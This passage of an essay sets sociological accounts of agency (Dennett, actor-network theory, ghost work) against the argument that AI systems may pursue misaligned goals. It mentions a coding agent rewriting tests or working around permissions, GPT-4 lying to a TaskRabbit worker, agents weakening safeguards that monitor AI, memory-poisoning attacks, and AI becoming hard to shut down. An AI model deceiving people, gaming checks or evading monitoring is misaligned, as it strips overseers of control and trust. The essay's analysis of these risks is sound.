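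Their main example is a mouse that starts on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. If the experimenter then starts putting the cheese on the right only a tenth of the time, these probabilities swap. Once the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it will start going left if it is after cheese, but not if it just has a habit of turning right.

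Kenton and colleagues apply the definition strictly and reach a result that STS scholars might welcome. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. The same goes for most systems that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts, but the finished system generally doesn't, so much of its goal-directedness comes from the process that made it. Language models complicate this because they can adapt even though their weights may be fixed. If a model reads that a file has moved, it can look in the new place.

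Other researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, distinguish a model's abilities from how fully it uses them. They estimate how well a model could do on a task if it made full use of its abilities, then compare that with how well it does. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

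Some theorists set a stricter standard for agency. *A Matter of Time* (2026) draws its concept of agency from biology and counts a system as goal-directed only if it acts to keep itself in existence, which excludes goals assigned by a designer. A guided missile has no goals by that standard, but people in its path still need to know that it will change course to follow them.

### Dennett's two stances

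Much of this work draws on Dennett's distinction between ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the design stance predicts that the thing will do what its makers designed it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Someone who takes the intentional stance credits the thing with beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those goals if those beliefs were true.

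A chess engine shows why the intentional stance is useful. Hardly anyone can predict a strong engine's next move by working through its code. A player does much better by assuming that it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules and the position. The engine will probably play the only move that saves its queen, and will probably find another defence if the player has prevented one.

None of this requires the player to believe that the engine has a mind. Saying that the engine wants to win means that its moves fit a certain pattern and will keep fitting it in positions nobody has tried yet. It doesn't imply that the engine has experiences, or that some part of the program is the desire to win. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarise Dennett as holding, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed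 agent, only a question of how well that description fits its behaviour.

Dennett's account is close to the relational view because someone ascribes agency to the machine in both. But in Dennett's account that person can be wrong, because a chess engine may not play the move they predicted.

The design stance is less help with misalignment. It works only as long as a thing does what its makers meant it to do.

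Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In a maze without cheese, a mouse searching for cheese may look just like one wandering about. Even when there is cheese, it is hard to tell whether the mouse wants that piece, any piece, or only to stop being hungry. To look for goals inside a system, they also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the weights to another program. That program did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned.

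Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the same behaviour can fit many goals, though a tester can rule some out by swapping the cheese for other food. The experiment with networks shows less than they suggest. Their program couldn't identify a network's task from the raw numbers, but anyone who gave the networks examples from both tasks could probably have told them apart by their answers. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend putting AI systems in realistic simulations and watching what they do, without assuming that they have intentions. A researcher can accept all of this and still test whether a system will work around an obstacle.

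### A coding agent on both accounts

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to get a program to pass its tests. Partway through, a command fails because the agent doesn't have permission to change a file.

Researchers who define goals by behaviour would look at earlier trials in which someone had blocked the agent's way. If it usually found another route, such as copying the file elsewhere or rewriting the tests so that they passed, they would expect something similar here. They might advise the company to lock the tests as well. Timaite and Castelle cite Kockelman's argument that language models have access only to words alongside other words, and hardly any access to the world, but he was discussing models without outside software. A coding agent gets an error message when a command fails and can act on it.

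Sociologists who study ascription would ask whether any of the staff review the agent's changes, and whether the staff accept "the agent did it" as an explanation when something breaks. From this they could predict whether the company will let the agent release software unsupervised, and who will have to answer for a failure. Behavioural tests of the agent can't predict either, so the two accounts address different questions here.

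To find a real disagreement about the agent, we would have to change only the ascription of agency. Imagine that the company's lawyers rename the product a "tool" and everyone starts treating it as one, while its weights, instructions and permissions stay the same. On the relational view, it would then have less agency or none. Someone who concluded that it would therefore stop looking for ways around the blocked file would be making a real prediction, but almost certainly a false one, because nothing that produces the behaviour has changed. People can guard against behaviour without holding whatever produces it responsible, as they do when they lock their bins against raccoons.

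Timaite and Castelle don't make that prediction. Without it, the two sides disagree only about which of two things should be called "agency". They may not have to choose, since *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) treats agency as having several kinds and levels. The argument about misaligned goals depends only on the behavioural kind.

Treating a system as an agent can still change what it does, by changing its circumstances. People who regard a program as an agent are more likely to give it passwords, money and long tasks, and a regulator can take these away by withdrawing the program's licence. A language model may also act differently if its user's instructions address it as an independent agent. Alignment researchers therefore have reason to study how people treat AI systems, and to vary that treatment in their experiments.

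If the agent runs overnight and nobody reads its output, no one is there to treat it as an agent or a tool, but it will still either copy the file or leave it alone. Behavioural evidence also has a weakness here, because researchers mostly collect it in tests, and a system that detects signs of a test may behave differently without them. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording ordinary work and varying the signs that someone is watching, but not by surveying what people think of the agent.

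## Actor-network theory and agency spread across people and things

Actor-network theory starts from arrangements of people and things, such as a coding agent working with passwords, files and staff who may or may not read its output. Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed the theory from the early 1980s, and they count anything that makes a difference to a course of action as an actor. Latour dropped the requirement that actors be humans with intentions. In a 2005 book that Timaite and Castelle quote, he remarks that under this requirement it is hard to see how a hammer, a cat or a door-closer could act.

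People who call AI systems agents might seem to have an ally here, but their critics can use the theory just as easily.

### Scallops, fishermen and three biologists

The theory's best-known case began at a conference in Brest in 1972. Scallop stocks there had collapsed after hard winters, starfish attacks and year-round dredging, and stocks in nearby St Brieuc Bay were falling too. Three French researchers had seen growers in Japan raise scallop larvae on collectors hung in the sea, out of reach of predators, and wanted to know whether the French species would also anchor itself to a collector. *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) follows their attempt to win everyone else over.

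Callon uses "translation" to mean getting others to change course so that they pursue their aims by way of yours, and then speaking on their behalf. He divides it into four overlapping stages.

The researchers first made themselves indispensable by how they defined the problem. The fishermen wanted a living, other scientists wanted knowledge, and the scallops needed shelter to survive. The researchers argued that all of this depended on finding out how larvae anchor. Callon calls this an obligatory passage point, something others must go through to get what they want. Next, the researchers cut their prospective allies off from rival influences, in the larvae's case by using fine-netted bags that kept out starfish. They then bargained over roles. They tried different depths and materials until more larvae anchored, and other scientists accepted the results on condition that the researchers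 credited earlier work. Finally, about a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, much as a few delegates represented the fishermen. Callon compares counting the larvae to counting votes.

The alliance did not last. When the researchers repeated the experiment in later years, the collectors stayed empty. One Christmas Eve, fishermen dredged up the first experiment's young scallops, which the researchers had been protecting on the seabed, and the project's funders began to have doubts. Callon concludes that power results from alliances like this one, so it can't explain how they form.

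In his study of scallop farming in St Brieuc Bay, Michel Callon describes the fishermen and the scallop larvae in the same words, writing that both became "dissidents" or betrayed their spokesmen. He calls this approach "generalised symmetry", and it extends Bloor's rule about true and false beliefs to nature and society. In his notes, he warns readers not to take this language to mean that scallops have opinions. Whether their conduct is caused by their genes or a divine plan doesn't matter to his account. The scallops act because they either attach themselves or don't, and other people's plans depend on whether they do.

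### A door-closer, a key and a gun

Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992) begins with a notice on a door in Paris announcing that the "groom", a mechanical door-closer, was on strike. A hinged door lets people go through a wall without knocking it down and rebuilding it, but visitors leave the door open and let in the cold. A porter could shut it, or a spring and a hydraulic piston could do so. Latour calls handing over a task in this way delegation, and he measures what a delegate does by imagining the work that others would have to do without it.

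Delegates also require certain things of people. A strong spring slams the door on anyone who follows another person too closely. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but it stores energy from each visitor's push, and Latour's grandmother could not push hard enough to get in. His colleagues call collecting energy this way an obligatory passage point, a name he thinks suits a door.

Latour borrows the word "actant" from semiotics, the study of signs and stories. An actant is anything that acts, while an actor is whatever people treat as the source of the action. A sixteenth-century meat roaster in Beaune illustrates the difference. A little figure called le Petit Bertrand appears to turn the spit by a handle, but a heavy stone turns it after a cook has wound the stone up. The stone is an actant, but le Petit Bertrand is the actor because people treat him as the source of the motion.

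In Berlin, Latour found a lock designed for tenants who forgot to lock the front door behind them. The key has two identical ends. After unlocking the door, a tenant can get the key back only by pushing it through to the other side and locking the door again. But a tenant can also turn the key while the door is open, and the bolt then keeps the door from closing. Latour concludes that no artefact is idiot-proof. In most of his examples, people defeat the machine. One driver, for instance, has mechanics disconnect a sensor that keeps the car from starting until the seat belt is fastened. The argument from misaligned goals concerns a less familiar case, in which the delegate itself, the machine given the task, circumvents the arrangement.

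Latour's most quoted example comes from the American argument over gun control, where one side says guns kill people and the other says people kill people. In *On Technical Mediation*, Latour (1994) rejects both slogans. A person who meant only to hurt someone may want to kill once they are holding a gun. The actor is the person and the gun together, and it has a goal the person did not have before picking up the gun.

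In a companion paper, Latour went further and wrote that neither a human nor a technique can be said to exist, only exchanges of properties between them. This is hard to accept because some guns go off when their owners drop them, and the remedy is to recall that type of gun. The gun and its owner together may be the right thing to study after a murder, but someone investigating an accidental shot still needs to take the gun apart. Similarly, a chatbot and its user may together do what neither would have done alone, and one of them may still have a fault of its own.

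When an arrangement of many parts works well, people stop noticing the parts and treat it as one thing, which Latour calls black-boxing. An accident can make people notice the parts again. After the space shuttle exploded, he recalls, hundreds of inspectors, engineers and members of Congress went through tens of thousands of pages of drafts and orders that nobody outside NASA had thought about before.

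### If a door-closer acts, a language model acts

By Latour's rule, a coding agent does a great deal, because a company that removed it would have to hire programmers or leave the work undone. The objection that only humans act is weak, because it implies that the larvae did nothing to the biologists' plans. The biologists' decisions alone can't explain the empty collectors, since much the same decisions had produced larvae the first time. For the same reason, a critic can't explain everything an AI system does by listing the decisions of the people who built it.

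But this establishes very little about AI. Callon can say that larvae act without knowing whether they have motives, so someone can agree that a language model acts in his sense and still deny that it would ever look for a way around an obstacle. A door-closer, for example, pushes against a wedge just as it pushes against air, and if the wedge slips and the door shuts, the door-closer has not tried anything new.

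Latour's comparison between the hinge and the porter is more useful. A hinge takes work to install but afterwards needs only a little oil. A porter who has been reliable for two months may still fail on the sixty-second day, so his employer has to keep supervising him. Latour presents this as a difference between human and nonhuman delegates, but a coding agent is more like the porter. Its weights may be fixed, but what it does depends on the instructions and files it is given, which change from day to day. A company that uses a coding agent also lets it choose how to do the task, which engineers decided in advance for the hinge.

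Actor-network theory allows this kind of delegation. Latour says he does not try to assign some abilities permanently to humans and others to nonhumans. He wants to see how abilities are spread among them in each case, and choosing a method could be one that has passed from humans to nonhumans.

### What one "agent" consists of

Critics can reply that actor-network theory defines agency so broadly that having it does not set AI apart. If scallops and hinges are actors, calling a language model an actor is no reason for alarm. The critics are right about the word "actor", so people who are alarmed about AI will have to point to something else, such as the system's speed, its reach or its ability to change plans.

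A more substantial argument is that an apparent single actor is really a network whose other members are out of sight. One good example is OpenClaw, an AI agent released in November 2025 that runs on its user's computer and can send emails, write programs and buy things online. Wieczorek (2026), in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, lists its components. OpenClaw relies on an outside language model, such as Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Text files hold the agent's name, tone and principles, along with facts about its user. Another file lists tasks to check on without being asked. The agent keeps daily logs as a kind of memory and reads the latest ones at the start of each session. It can also get new skills from an online marketplace. In March 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 2.8 million agents, each of which appeared as a single participant.

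These other parts affect what the agent does. Wieczorek cites Wang and colleagues, who found that attackers could change an OpenClaw agent's behaviour by altering its stored memories. Someone who tested only the language model would miss this vulnerability.

According to Sayes, in a passage quoted by The Society Pages, proponents of actor-network theory don't use the word "nonhuman" for things so large that they are literally composed of humans and nonhumans. On that usage, the word covers a set of weights but not a chatbot service with thousands of employees.

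Still, some members of a network contribute more than others, and Latour's rule helps to identify them. If someone took le Petit Bertrand off the roaster, the meat would keep turning. An OpenClaw agent that lost its name and emoji would probably keep sending emails, but without a language model it would do nothing. If an agent keeps deleting files its user needs, and stops only when the user connects a different model, the user has good reason to blame the original model. Tracing the network would then lead back to one member, contrary to what a critic of the agentic framing would hope.

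### Power without a mind

Callon's account of power suggests another way to apply the theory to AI, whether or not AI systems deserve to be called agents. The three biologists he studied became influential because others had to go through them, and a machine can come to hold the same position without wanting anything.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to decide which test results its doctors see first. At the beginning, nurses can still sort the results by hand. Then the hospital stops training them to do it, the laboratories switch to a format that only the model reads easily, and insurers start asking for the model's scores. How soon a patient gets treatment now depends on how the model sorts the results, even if nobody trusts it or thinks about it.

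The hospital also finds it harder to switch the model off. Suppose the hospital will switch it off only when the expected harm from keeping it exceeds the cost of doing without it. A day without the model costs £10,000 while the nurses can still take over, and £1 million once they can't. The hospital will then accept up to a hundred times as much expected harm per day before switching the model off, even though the model did nothing to cause this change.

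This is close to the worry that AI systems will seek power. According to the argument from misaligned goals, a system that ranks plans by their results will tend to favour plans that make shutdown less likely, and becoming indispensable is an obvious example. In the hospital, people make shutdown less likely for their own reasons. The result is similar, and explaining it doesn't require a theory of what goes on inside the model.

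In St Brieuc Bay, however, the researchers who spoke for the larvae gained influence, and the larvae did not. In the hospital, the company that supplies the model may gain influence, since it can raise its prices or change how the model sorts. The model has power of its own only to the extent that its dispositions, rather than the company's choices, determine the outcome.

The biologists and the door-closer also differ in how they respond when people start to go elsewhere. After their failures, the biologists redesigned their equipment and launched a large campaign to win the fishermen back, whereas a door-closer does nothing about people who use another entrance. The argument from misaligned goals depends on whether a language model would behave more like the biologists or the door-closer, and actor-network theory can't be used to predict this.

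Both possibilities are reasons to keep alternatives available. Callon's alliance collapsed quickly because the fishermen could still dredge the bay. A regulator could ask how many hospitals would manage for a week without a particular model, and require hospitals to practice doing so. These precautions would limit the supplier's power and make it easier to switch off a model that turned out to be misaligned.

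### The quarrel over who speaks for the scallops

The sharpest early attack came from other sociologists of science, Collins and Yearley (1992). Their paper *Epistemological chicken* is named after the game of running across a road in front of traffic, in which the last person to cross wins. They thought each new school in their field was trying to outdo the one before in giving up common sense.

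In their view, sociologists had made progress by explaining what scientists believe without relying on what scientists say about nature. A sociologist who counts scallops among the actors has to say what the scallops did, either by repeating what marine biologists report or by learning to do marine biology. Both options give scientists back the authority that sociologists had stopped taking for granted, which makes the approach rather conservative even though it looked very radical.

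Callon and Latour (1992), in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, sum up the charge against them as bringing back naturalism and technical determinism. They reply that their critics can imagine only explanations that start from nature or from society, whereas Callon and Latour want to study how people come to divide the world into the two. This is consistent with Callon's scallop paper, where he says that all that counts is how the participants define the scallops' conduct. But it doesn't fully meet the objection. The researchers found the later collectors empty of larvae rather than defining them that way, and Callon needs that fact to explain why their support began to weaken.

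Collins and Yearley's objection makes it hard to settle an argument about AI by citing actor-network theory. To say what difference a language model made, a sociologist has to know what would have happened without it, and must either take an AI researcher's word for this or test it directly. Latour admits in a note that Collins had pointed out dangers in this kind of reasoning. The dangers are smaller with software than with scallops, because a tester can often repeat a task with a different model and compare the results.

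### Resistance without intention

Pickering (1993), in *The Mangle of Practice*, agreed with Callon and Latour that material things act on scientists, but he held that only humans have intentions. He used "resistance" to mean something blocking a scientist from reaching a goal, and "accommodation" to mean the scientist changing the plan, the equipment or the goal in response.

One of his cases is Donald Glaser's invention of the bubble chamber, a vessel of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. Glaser wanted to use it to study cosmic rays, but they arrive unpredictably and he could not get them to trigger the chamber in time. He eventually took his chambers to particle accelerators, where experimenters know when the particles are coming. The chamber changed his career, although it had no aims of its own.

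Much of what goes wrong in training an AI model fits this description. Developers reward one kind of behaviour, get another, and adjust the training. But Pickering's term covers both obstacles that stay the same whatever people try and obstacles that adjust to block each new attempt. Glaser's chamber was the first kind. Alignment researchers can use obstacle tests to find out which kind a model resembles.

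### Who gains when a thing counts as an agent

In *Reframing and grounding nonhuman agency*, Casper (1994) objected to actor-network theory on political grounds. She had studied fetal surgery, where doctors treat the fetus as a patient in its own right and the pregnant woman, whom they also have to cut open, can be overlooked. Scientists who do research with fetal tissue, by contrast, treat it as material. Casper therefore asked who decides what counts as an agent, and how this affects the other people involved. Timaite and Castelle reject actor-network theory partly for this reason, and take from Casper the warning that crediting nonhumans with agency may deflect attention from the people in charge.

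The warning applies to companies that sell AI agents, but denying that a thing has agency can be just as convenient. "People kill people" suits gun makers because it puts all the responsibility on their customers. After an accident, an AI company could describe its product as an autonomous agent whose behaviour nobody could have predicted, or as a mere tool that the customer misused. Either description would leave out the company's own decisions about how to train the model and what to connect it to. Latour's method would include those decisions in the account of the accident, along with the model and the customer.

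## The human labour behind systems that seem to run themselves

AI systems often depend on the work of people their customers never hear about. Critics often cite this hidden labour as evidence that AI is less autonomous than it looks. In her encyclopedia article, Bender quotes the line "AI is always people" from the book she wrote with Alex Hanna. She thinks companies hide the work because they want buyers to credit the software, or the engineers who built it.

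The people behind seemingly automatic systems do very different kinds of work. Some secretly do what a company says its software does. Others assist a system that mostly runs without them, or label the examples that developers use to train one. If they all stopped work, the fake system would stop at once and the assisted system would get stuck more often, but a system that needed people only to label its training data would carry on as before.

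### Ghost work and heteromation

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined the term "ghost work" for the small paid tasks that people do unseen behind apps and websites. In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, they describe an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard. Uber's software can't match his selfie to the photograph on file, so it sends both pictures to a worker in Hyderabad, who has a few moments to decide whether they show the same man. Neither the driver nor his passenger knows that she exists.

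Gray and Suri expect this kind of work to continue as software improves, because each time software takes over a task, companies attempt something harder that again needs people. They call this the "paradox of automation's last mile".

In a 2025 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender draws on Gray and Suri to explain how online platforms hide their workers by showing each one to clients only as an ID number and selling them as interchangeable. Her encyclopedia article quotes researchers who praised one of these platforms, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, because it let them use "human computation as a function call", as if the workers were a piece of code.

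Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi's term "heteromation" covers more people. In automation, a machine takes over a task, whereas in heteromation, a computer system depends on work that people are induced to do for little or no money while somebody else takes the profit. The workers may not think of it as work. One example is the CAPTCHA, the puzzle that website visitors solve to prove they are human. Bender cites research showing that Google used the answers to train software to read scanned text and to process images for autonomous vehicles.

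Both concepts are about who does the work and who gains from it. A system can rely on the exploitation of many people and still need very little human help while it runs, so measuring autonomy requires figures on how much help particular systems need.

### Shops that seemed to need no cashiers

The shopping app Nate promised to let users buy from any online shop with one tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that Nate's AI made the purchases without human help, except in unusual cases. The prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. When The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2022 that people were handling most orders, Nate called doubts about its technology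 baseless.

If the prosecutors are right, Nate's autonomous shopper did not exist. The writer Astra Taylor calls such fake automation "fauxtomation". Cases like this are a good reason to check what companies claim, but they don't show that software is unable to shop. OpenClaw agents, for example, can shop for their users.

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops are harder to classify. Cameras and shelf sensors record what customers pick up, and Amazon charges them after they leave. In 2024, The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India were working on the system, and that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 had needed human review, compared with Amazon's target of 50. Amazon disputed this, saying that the workers mostly labelled video to improve the software and checked only a small minority of visits, when the software could not tell what someone had bought.

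Bender lists Amazon's Just Walk Out among systems that people monitor or "flat-out" run. By The Information's figures, people were involved in about 700 of every 1,000 sales. Amazon says the workers were mainly training the software and the shops ran largely without them. Both accounts describe some of the same workers, so counting them can't settle how autonomous the shops were. That depends on how many customers would have received a wrong bill, or no bill, without the reviewers.

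### One assistant for 43 cars

Driverless cars also have remote staff, and the companies have disclosed more about them. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about the people who help their vehicles from a distance, including how often they step in. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators (RAOs) report* says this help raises questions about "the true level of autonomy" the companies have achieved.

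Waymo (2026), the leading robotaxi company, disclosed that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time. Its 3,000 cars gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. About half of the assistants were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

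This works out at one assistant for about 43 cars. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for about every 34 rides, which is 106 seconds per ride. The cars drove about ten miles per ride, including the trips between passengers. If they averaged 20 miles an hour, a human driver would have spent half an hour on each ride, and the assistants spent about 6% as long. The true share is probably lower, since some assistants must have been waiting for something to do.

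If each assistant helps one car at a time, 70 assistants can help 2.3% of 3,000 cars at once, or 4.7% if only half the fleet is on the road. These figures are similar to those from Waymo's former rival Cruise, whose chief executive said in 2023 that its cars were getting remote help 2 to 4% of the time.

Waymo also says that its assistants don't drive. They advise the car, for instance when it encounters something confusing. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters report published by Interaksyon, notes that the car can reject the advice. The Star's version of the story (2026) explains that only a response team based in the United States could move a stopped car. Waymo said that it had never used this power on American roads in normal operation.

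Even so, 106 seconds can matter a lot, depending on when they come. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an assistant a request for confirmation. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that so many requests arrived at once that some cars had to wait for an answer and added to the congestion. A small staff is enough only while the cars need help at different times. A regulator would therefore want to know how the service copes on its worst day, as well as the average number of cars per assistant. The assistants have an interest in this too, because they may be blamed for a crash if they give hurried advice.

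Waymo has grown since February. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September in California alone, or about 357,000 a week. Without a newer count of assistants, we can't tell whether each ride needs less help than before.

Gray and Suri and the car companies could also both be right about the trend. If the share of rides needing help falls from 5% to 1% while the number of rides grows from 100,000 to a million, the number needing help doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. The company hires more assistants, as Gray and Suri would expect, even though the typical ride has become more autonomous.

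### How much steering AI research agents need

AI companies now use agents for part of their own research, and some have published estimates of how much help the agents need. In November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers its coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October the agents completed without human intervention 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

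Success rates also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they had learned to hand over the easier ones, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved.

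Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and says that humans remain involved even where AI has automated parts of it. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These statements may be compatible, since AI can help a lot while people keep steering it, but they differ considerably in emphasis.

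OpenAI's 46% and Google DeepMind's 88% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that one company's agents are more independent. OpenAI counts tasks that researchers chose to delegate, whereas Google DeepMind counts changes to code, and a change probably counts as steered whether a person redesigned it or corrected one line. Anthropic uses a third measure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

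People still do more of the work when it is hard to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which researchers gave leading agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars' worth of computing credits. It concludes that agents cannot yet do this kind of research. Two papers are a small sample, but some OpenAI staff also complained in interviews about the research judgment of their agents. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

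These findings show that research agents depended on people in late 2026, but were becoming less dependent on the tasks that OpenAI and Anthropic measured. Someone who helps an agent is not necessarily watching it, though critics who cite human involvement often assume so. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day watching them would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work.

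An agent that needs help with most of its tasks can also do damage during the rest. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI incident report from 20 October about two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A low success rate doesn't rule out such incidents, because an agent that often gets stuck on research code may still be able to change a setting in a monitoring program easily.

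### Work that went into training

Data labellers are probably the best-known hidden workers in AI. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label passages about sexual abuse, violence and hate. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that would help keep such material out of ChatGPT. Sama's workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while the contracts required OpenAI to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Some workers told Time that reading the passages had caused them lasting distress.

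OpenAI replied that the work was necessary to make its systems safer, and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Sama said it offered counselling. The workers recalled having to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama put the number at 70.

Not all of this work is cheap. Bender notes that Mercor, which supplies AI companies with doctors, lawyers and physicists to produce training data, was valued at $10 billion in late 2025. She also cites a 2020 estimate by the research firm Cognilytica that about 80% of the effort in making a machine-learning product goes into data.

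These facts matter a great deal for what AI companies owe to the people they rely on. They also undermine the idea that a chatbot's abilities come entirely from people inside the laboratory. But they are poor evidence about autonomy, which depends on what happens when a system uses an ability, not on where the ability came from. Somebody who clicked on pictures of traffic lights in a CAPTCHA may have helped to train a driverless car, but can't make it brake. The Kenyan labellers' contract ended before ChatGPT was released, and the filter could work without them present.

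Training adjusts a model until its output fits the labellers' judgments, rather than storing those judgments to be looked up later. The model then has to deal with cases that no labeller saw, and the labellers' decisions don't settle what it will do in them. These cases are a problem for any critic who argues that the system only carries out what people have already decided.

Training labour bears more directly on misalignment. Developers use people's ratings as a stand-in for what people want, and the argument from misaligned goals is partly about how a stand-in can go wrong. A labeller who reads 250 passages in nine hours has just over two minutes for each, or nearly eight at Sama's figure of 70. A hurried worker is more likely to reward an answer because it looks right, and developers then train the model to produce such answers. People who study labellers' pay and working conditions may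 therefore find causes of misalignment that they would miss by looking only at the finished model.

### Whether people could stop AI by no longer maintaining it

Critics' better argument about labour is that AI systems now depend on people to replace burnt-out chips, repair leaking cooling systems and run power stations. If these people stopped working, every AI system would eventually stop too, however capable it was. A system that pushed humanity aside would therefore lose its own electricity supply. Bareis and colleagues' complaint that papers on rogue AI seldom mention chips or server farms is strongest here.

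Even robotaxis depend on human labour. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviews a depot worker about maintaining Waymo's cars, which includes removing faeces from the back seat. The cars can drive without the depot staff, but someone has to clean them before the next passenger gets in.

The argument is sound, within limits. A system that plans ahead would have a reason to avoid open conflict with people, at least until machines can do the maintenance. An account of a sudden takeover would also need to explain who keeps the power on afterwards, which some stories about rogue AI don't do.

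The people a system depends on can stop it only if they act together. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell makes a related point about energy in *Carbon Democracy* (2011). Coal miners and railwaymen could once bring an industrial country to a halt, because nearly all its energy passed through a few places where they worked. They used this power to win political rights. Oil needed fewer workers and moved by pipeline and tanker, which made strikes easier to get round. On Mitchell's account, industrial countries still depended on human labour, but workers were less able to use that dependence as leverage.

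The same could happen with data centres. Suppose one needs 50 technicians and 1,000 people nearby could do the job. If 90% of them refused on principle, the remaining 100 would still be twice as many as it needed. The few engineers who can repair the machines that make advanced chips would be much harder to replace, but their refusal would take longer to have an effect. If a tenth of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, nearly three quarters would still be working after three years. Cutting the power works at once and takes very few people, provided they have access to the switch and know that they should use it.

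Most maintenance workers would have no particular reason to refuse to keep an AI system running. They work for companies that want it to stay on, and they have rent to pay. The system wouldn't have to persuade them, since their employers would go on paying them. If it did need more help, it could try to hire people itself. In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA. With a good deal of help from the researchers, the model sent a request to a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and he gave it the answer.

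Ghost work makes this kind of hiring easier. A platform that identifies workers to clients only by ID number may tell workers just as little about the clients, and someone given one small piece of a job can't easily see what the whole job is for. Critics describe these arrangements to show that AI depends on people. But the arrangements also show that people will do a job without knowing whom or what they are doing it for, and the argument from upkeep depends on their knowing.

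AI systems' dependence on human upkeep is therefore a safeguard, but a weak one if nobody prepares to use it. A government could strengthen it by giving named people at each large data centre the authority to cut the power, and by protecting their jobs if they do so in good faith. It could also require companies to find out who their AI agents are hiring. How long these measures would work depends partly on how soon robots can replace a chip or mend a cooling pipe.

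## Who is blamed when an AI system causes harm

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human near an automated system can take the blame for a failure he or she barely controlled, protecting the technology's reputation. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the driver. For example, a remote assistant who advises a robotaxi could be blamed for its crash, even after having only seconds to answer its request.

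Critics of the agentic framing worry more about blame falling on the machine. They argue that when a company calls its product an agent, the product seems to have chosen to do harm, and the people who built and deployed it seem less responsible.

### The pilots of Air France 447

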